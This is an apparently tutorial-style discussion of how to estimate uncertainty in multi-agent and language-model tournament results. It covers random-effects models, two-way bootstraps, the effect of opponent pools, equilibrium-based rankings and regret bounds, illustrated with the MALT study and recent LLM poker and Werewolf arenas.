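Researchers can use a random-effects model instead of resampling. They estimate the variances of games, opponents and the remainder, and put them into the formula for the variance of the mean. In a complete table, these estimates require only a few sums of squares. McCullagh notes that this method gives a satisfactory variance estimate in large tables where the bootstrap fails. The usual version replaces any negative estimate for games or opponents with zero, so the estimated variance of the mean can't be negative.

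The model also shows where the uncertainty comes from, which helps in planning the next experiment. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* describes how researchers can use the estimated variances to predict how reliable an average would be with other numbers of prompts, models and runs. Researchers also have to decide which factors to treat as sampled. The tutorial recommends treating the models as sampled if the conclusion is about competent language models in general.

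Owen argues for the bootstrap because random-effects models are hard to fit when the data are very uneven, as with films that have from three to 232,944 ratings. Effects may also be far from normal, and some customers vary much more than others. The two-way bootstrap handles such differences without modelling them. These arguments are weaker for the MALT study, where every algorithm played every opponent in every game. The unbiased formula with a t multiplier is simpler there and avoids tripling the remainder. The bootstrap is still useful for statistics that have no simple variance formula, such as an algorithm's rank.

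*Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (Humphrey and Swingley, 2018) combines the two approaches for results between 0 and 1. Humphrey and Swingley include all the random effects in the model but resample only the factor with the most levels, because they found that resampling several factors at once was too conservative. In their simulations with two random effects, coverage depended mainly on the factor with fewer levels. Coverage was good when that factor had 20 or more levels but weaker when it had ten.

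In the MALT study, their rule would mean resampling only the games. That can be reasonable for comparisons like theirs, in which effects shared by both sides cancel. But it would understate the uncertainty in an algorithm's mean reward against new opponents. In the example, resampling only the games gives a standard error of about 0.0074, when the true one is 0.0226.

A model can't make up for a shortage of opponents either, because it has to estimate $\sigma_B^2$ from them. In the example, the opponent effects have a standard deviation of 0.07. If that estimate came from eleven normally distributed effects, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation would run from 0.05 to 0.12. With three opponents it would run from 0.04 to 0.44, which covers most of the possible values on a scale from 0 to 1. An experimenter with only three opponents would do better to report the mean reward against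 each one separately, with an interval based on resampled games.

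## What a mean over opponents can show

Resampling opponents shows how much the mean would vary if the pool were a random sample. It can't correct for a pool that contains too many opponents of one kind, because the resamples tend to have the same imbalance.

Suppose algorithm X earns 0.9 on average against weak opponents and 0.5 against strong ones, while Y earns 0.7 against both. If a share w of the pool is weak, X's mean reward is 0.5 + 0.4w, so X and Y tie when half the pool is weak. The table shows 95% intervals for three pools of ten opponents, with the opponents held fixed. There are 1,000 independent runs against each opponent, and the rewards in those runs have a standard deviation of 0.3.

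| Pool | Interval for X | Interval for Y | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weak, 6 strong | 0.654 to 0.666 | 0.694 to 0.706 | Y |
| 5 weak, 5 strong | 0.694 to 0.706 | 0.694 to 0.706 | Neither |
| 6 weak, 4 strong | 0.734 to 0.746 | 0.694 to 0.706 | X |

Swapping two opponents reverses the ranking, and the intervals are equally narrow before and after. Each interval is correct for its own pool of opponents, so more runs would only make the opposite conclusions look more certain.

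Resampling opponents widens X's interval in the last pool to about 0.62–0.86, which correctly leaves the comparison undecided. But with 200 opponents in the same proportions, the interval would shrink to about 0.71–0.77, and X would again appear better, even if most opponents outside the pool are strong.

### Copies and weak entrants

Adding copies of an opponent has the same effect. If someone adds three copies of one weak opponent to the pool of five weak and five strong, eight of the thirteen opponents are weak, and X's mean rises from 0.70 to 0.75 even though neither X nor Y has changed.

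The MALT pool contains two nearly identical algorithms, minimax-Q and minimax-Q-IDR, which differs only in first removing dominated actions. Zawadzki and colleagues compared the two algorithms' reward distributions and found no significant difference in 118 of at most 143 combinations of generator and opponent. As opponents, the two account for 2/11, or 18%, of the weight in every algorithm's mean reward.

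This pair probably decided which algorithm came first. Q-learning's lead of 0.004 over RVσ(t) is an average over eleven opponents, so the leads against each opponent add up to 0.044. As the best sets showed, Q-learning's interval lay entirely above that of RVσ(t) against both near-copies. Each interval used 1,200 rewards. With a standard deviation of 0.3 and half-size resamples, two such intervals separate only if the gap is at least

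$$5.54\times\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{1{,}200}}\approx0.048$$

Q-learning's leads against the two opponents must therefore add up to at least 0.096, more than twice its total lead across all eleven. Against the other nine, RVσ(t) must have led by an average of about 0.006 or more. Rounding in the published means doesn't change this conclusion, which holds for any standard deviation above about 0.17. Removing one of the two near-copies would eliminate roughly the whole lead.

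### Bootstrapping the whole table

Researchers can keep the full table of mean rewards, with a row for each algorithm and a column for each opponent, instead of averaging over opponents. Zawadzki and colleagues treated this table as a game, the "algorithm game". Two people each choose one of the eleven algorithms to play for them, and each earns their algorithm's mean reward against the other person's algorithm.

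An algorithm is strictly dominated if another algorithm earns more against every opponent in the table. A pure-strategy Nash equilibrium is here a pair of single algorithms, with no random mixing. Both properties depend on many estimated means at once, so there is no simple formula for their uncertainty, but the bootstrap can still be used:

1. Resample the recorded rewards.
2. Average them to rebuild the whole table.
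3. Find the dominated algorithms and the equilibria in the new table.
4. Repeat many times and count how often each result appears.

Zawadzki and colleagues built 10,000 tables this way, again with resamples of 6,600. They counted an algorithm as dominated if it was dominated in at least 95% of the tables.

| Algorithm | Share of tables in which it was strictly dominated |
|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, minimax-Q-IDR, random | 100% |
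| GIGA-WoLF | 54.1% |
| Fictitious play | 35.9% |
| Meta | 28.8% |
| AWESOME | 10.8% |
| GSA | 0.4% |
| Determined, Q-learning, RVσ(t) | 0% |

Three of the eleven opponents were therefore algorithms that nobody would choose from this list by mean reward. Rewards against those three still account for 27% of the weight in every algorithm's mean.

The only pure-strategy equilibria were Q-learning against itself, in 90.2% of the tables, and Q-learning against determined, in the other 9.8%. RVσ(t) was in neither, although it had the second-highest mean reward and was never dominated.

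### What the 90.2% means

Every table had exactly one of these equilibria, and which one depended only on whether Q-learning or the algorithm determined earned more against Q-learning. The 90.2% is the share of resampled tables in which Q-learning earned more.

This share depends on the size of the resamples. If the difference between the two means is roughly normal, 90.2% corresponds to a gap of 1.29 standard errors. Full-size resamples would shrink the standard error by a factor of √2, raising the gap to 1.83 standard errors and the share to about 97%. Both percentages are calculated as if rewards from the same game were independent.

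Resampled tables show how estimates vary around the observed table, so the percentage is not the probability that Q-learning against itself is the true equilibrium. It also does not predict how many people would choose Q-learning. All 10,000 tables contain the same eleven algorithms. If someone added a twelfth that earned more against Q-learning than Q-learning itself does, Q-learning against itself would no longer be an equilibrium, however often it had been one in the resampled tables.

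The result also applies only to people who choose an algorithm before they know the kind of game. When Zawadzki and colleagues analysed the generators separately, determined against itself was an equilibrium in more than 95% of the tables for seven of them. Q-learning against itself was the next most common symmetric equilibrium, with four generators. Games with normal covariant random payoffs had no significant pure-strategy equilibrium, while dispersion games had 22. Many algorithms earned exactly 1, the maximum reward, in most dispersion games, and such ties produce equilibria because nobody can gain by switching.

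### How much a player could gain by switching

A count of equilibria does not show whether a player would gain 0.001 or 0.1 by switching strategies. To estimate that gain, Wiedenbeck, Cassell and Wellman (2014), in *Bootstrap Statistics for Empirical Games*, keep one candidate equilibrium fixed, resample the observations behind every entry of the table, and calculate the most that any player could gain by switching alone. They call this gain regret, but they measure it against the strategies in the table, not against the best fixed action within a run. They use the 95th percentile of the resampled regrets as an upper bound on the true regret.

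They tested the bound on randomly generated games with known payoffs, scaled from 0 to 100, and added noise to each observation. In one class of games with very noisy payoffs, the bound held for 92.4% of pure-strategy equilibria with ten observations per entry and 94.7% with 100. With the extra observations, the bound fell from 34.4 points to 1.5. An equilibrium found from ten observations could be very far from a true one, but the large bound would at least indicate this. Coverage was lower, about 90%, in several experiments that usually stopped after only five observations.

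The same method gives a reassuring result for the MALT study. The observed gap between Q-learning and determined, both playing against Q-learning, is about 0.022. If rewards have a standard deviation of 0.3 and each entry in a half-size table uses about 600 rewards, the 95% upper bound on the gain from switching to determined is about 0.006. With full-size resamples, the bound would be zero.

Wiedenbeck and colleagues also used the bound to decide when to stop collecting data. They stopped once at least one equilibrium had an upper bound below a chosen threshold, which was 0.5 points in their experiments. In the noisiest random games, this rule used 94 observations per entry on average, while a rule based on the standard errors of individual payoffs always reached the limit of 1,000. But the average true regret was higher with the bound-based rule, at 0.93 compared with 0.52. They recommend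 collecting extra observations when payoffs are very noisy.

### From uncertain payoffs to uncertain rankings

*Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2019) studies rankings instead of equilibria. It uses α-Rank, which models players repeatedly switching to algorithms that earn more, and ranks each combination of algorithms by the share of time the process spends there. In its strictest form, α-Rank uses only which algorithm earns more in each comparison, so a small error in a payoff may have no effect, or it may reverse a comparison and change the ranking abruptly.

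They proved how many observations of each combination are enough to get every comparison right. For two players choosing among eleven algorithms, with rewards between 0 and 1 and 95% confidence, their bound becomes

$$N>\frac{2}{\Delta^2}\ln(9{,}680)\approx\frac{18.4}{\Delta^2}$$

where Δ is the smallest gap between two algorithms against the same opponent. A gap of 0.01 would require about 184,000 observations of each combination. The 1,200 rewards behind each entry in the MALT table would guarantee a correct ranking only if every gap were at least 0.12. This is a worst-case guarantee, so fewer observations will often be enough, but it shows why a table can be harder to estimate than a mean.

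When some comparisons remain uncertain, Rowland and colleagues start from an interval for each payoff and find the lowest and highest ranking weight that any payoff table within those intervals could produce. This is more cautious than a bootstrap because it includes tables in which every error favours the same algorithm. They applied this method to ten agents that had learned to play simulated soccer and found that the rankings were sensitive to uncertainty in the payoffs. Sampling until every comparison was settled also required many matches. Ten agents gave 900 comparisons, and the stricter versions of the procedure used the entire budget of 100,000 matches.

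### When each training run produces a different opponent

The algorithms in the MALT study learn during the match, but a neural network usually learns beforehand. Li and Wellman resample training seeds to account for differences between training runs. They trained each of 17 algorithms, including three simple rules for comparison, with ten seeds for a two-player negotiation game. They simulated 20,000 negotiations for every pair of resulting agents, then built a million tables by drawing ten seeds with replacement for each algorithm.

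When an algorithm plays itself, some pairs of agents come from the same training run and may cooperate unusually well. Such pairs make up 10% of the algorithm's self-play pairs in the original data but about 19% on average in a resample, because the same seed can be drawn more than once. Self-play results may therefore overstate how well independently trained agents play together.

Li and Wellman compared two scores. The uniform score is an algorithm's average payoff against the other algorithms, weighted equally, much like mean reward. The other score, regret, is how much less an algorithm earns than the best reply to an equilibrium mixture of opponents. In the first of their two negotiation games, G-Search-IDPPO had the third-highest uniform score but only the eighth-lowest regret, while R-NaD had the sixth-highest uniform score and the third-lowest regret. Li and Wellman prefer regret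 for finding robust algorithms because success against weak opponents can distort the uniform score.

Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) extend this approach to pricing algorithms in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*. They group pretrained policies by how well they cooperate and how easily others can exploit them, then repeatedly draw policies from each group and let them adapt during play. When firms had equal costs, each type of algorithm they tested had at least one equilibrium with collusive prices. When costs were unequal, letting Q-learning players choose their strategies rationally greatly reduced collusion, whereas earlier studies that gave both players identical settings had found that collusion persisted.

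### Recent tournaments

Researchers now also publish bootstrapped intervals for tournaments between language models. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had ten models from early 2026 play two-player poker, with 20,000 hands for each pair. Models retain earlier hands in memory within each 100-hand episode, so the bootstrap resamples whole episodes. The score is the number of big blinds (a standard bet) won per 100 hands. GPT-5.2 came first with 47 (interval 40 to 54), and Grok 4 was third with 27 (15 to 39).

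One weak opponent, GPT-5 mini, had a large effect on these means. It lost 95 big blinds per 100 hands, and because poker is zero-sum, its losses raised the means of the other nine models by 10.5 on average. Grok 4 won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini but had a winning record in only three of its nine pairings. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues conclude that its score came mainly from large wins in favourable pairings. The confidence interval for Grok 4's mean covers only the uncertainty against these nine opponents, and the mean might have been much lower against a different set.

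Shadarevian and colleagues adjust for the opponents each model met. They model the expected difference in winnings between two models in their betting games as the difference between the models' strengths. This matters because three models that joined later played only three to five opponents each. The adjustment works if a single number can describe a model's strength. That assumption would fail for algorithm X in the toy example, but it seems reasonable here because in 41 of the 47 pairs that met, the stronger model by this measure also won more chips, and none of the six exceptions was significant.

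The weakest entrant, Llama 3.3 70B, scored −2.56 chips per game, far behind the next weakest at −0.55. Leaving it out did not change the overall picture. Leaving out one game at a time changed the order only within groups of similarly strong models. These checks show more about how the pool and the games affect the results than the bootstrap does, because the bootstrap redraws pairs of deals and keeps the pool and the games fixed.

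*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) rates language-model agents by the quality of their solutions at different token budgets. It states that its intervals cover only variation between sessions on the tasks tested. The table compares what these studies resample.

| Study | What is redrawn | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Wellman | Training seeds | Algorithms and negotiation game |
| Luo and colleagues | Pretrained policies and starting states | Groups of policies and update rules |
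| Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues (poker) | 100-hand episodes | Models |
| Shadarevian and colleagues | Pairs of deals | Models and games |
| *When Agents Slow Down* | Whole sessions for each agent and task | Agents and tasks |

None of these methods redraws the list of competing algorithms or models.

### Equal weights or equilibrium weights

Equilibrium weights solve two problems with the plain average. A strictly dominated opponent gets no weight in any equilibrium, so adding one changes nothing. Copies of an opponent can share its weight, whereas the plain average counts each copy in full. Li and Wellman add that obviously flawed opponents should count for less because people are less likely to encounter them in practice.

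But the weights then depend on estimated payoffs. In the MALT study, the equilibrium of Q-learning against itself puts all the weight on Q-learning, so an algorithm's score would depend on 1,200 rewards instead of 13,200. If the rewards were independent with similar spreads, its standard error would be about 3.3 times as large. In the 9.8% of tables with the other equilibrium, one player faces the algorithm determined instead, so a small change in two means moves all the weight to a different opponent. With equal weights, changing one entry by 0.01 changes an algorithm's mean by only 0.0009.

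A table may also have several equilibria, as in dispersion games. Li and Wellman acknowledge that regret depends on which equilibrium the researcher selects. They use the one that spreads its weight most evenly, but this equilibrium is hard to compute in general and not always unique. Rowland and colleagues object that Nash-based rankings do not extend well beyond two-player zero-sum games.

Equilibrium weighting can still work well in practice. In the social deduction game Werewolf, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues compared an equilibrium-based rating with two conventional ones, using 1,000 bootstrap samples of 31,472 games. All three ranked the models in broadly the same order, but the equilibrium-based rating separated the best models more clearly.

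The strongest reason to keep the plain average is that real opponents may be irrational or use strategies outside the researcher's list. Li and Wellman say that an evaluation should reflect a particular kind of flawed opponent if there is reason to expect one. An average over a declared pool makes its weights explicit, and if researchers also publish the mean against each opponent, readers can substitute their own weights. Someone who expects 70% of opponents to be strong would calculate a mean of 0.62 for X and 0.70 for Y, and choose Y even if X won the original tournament.
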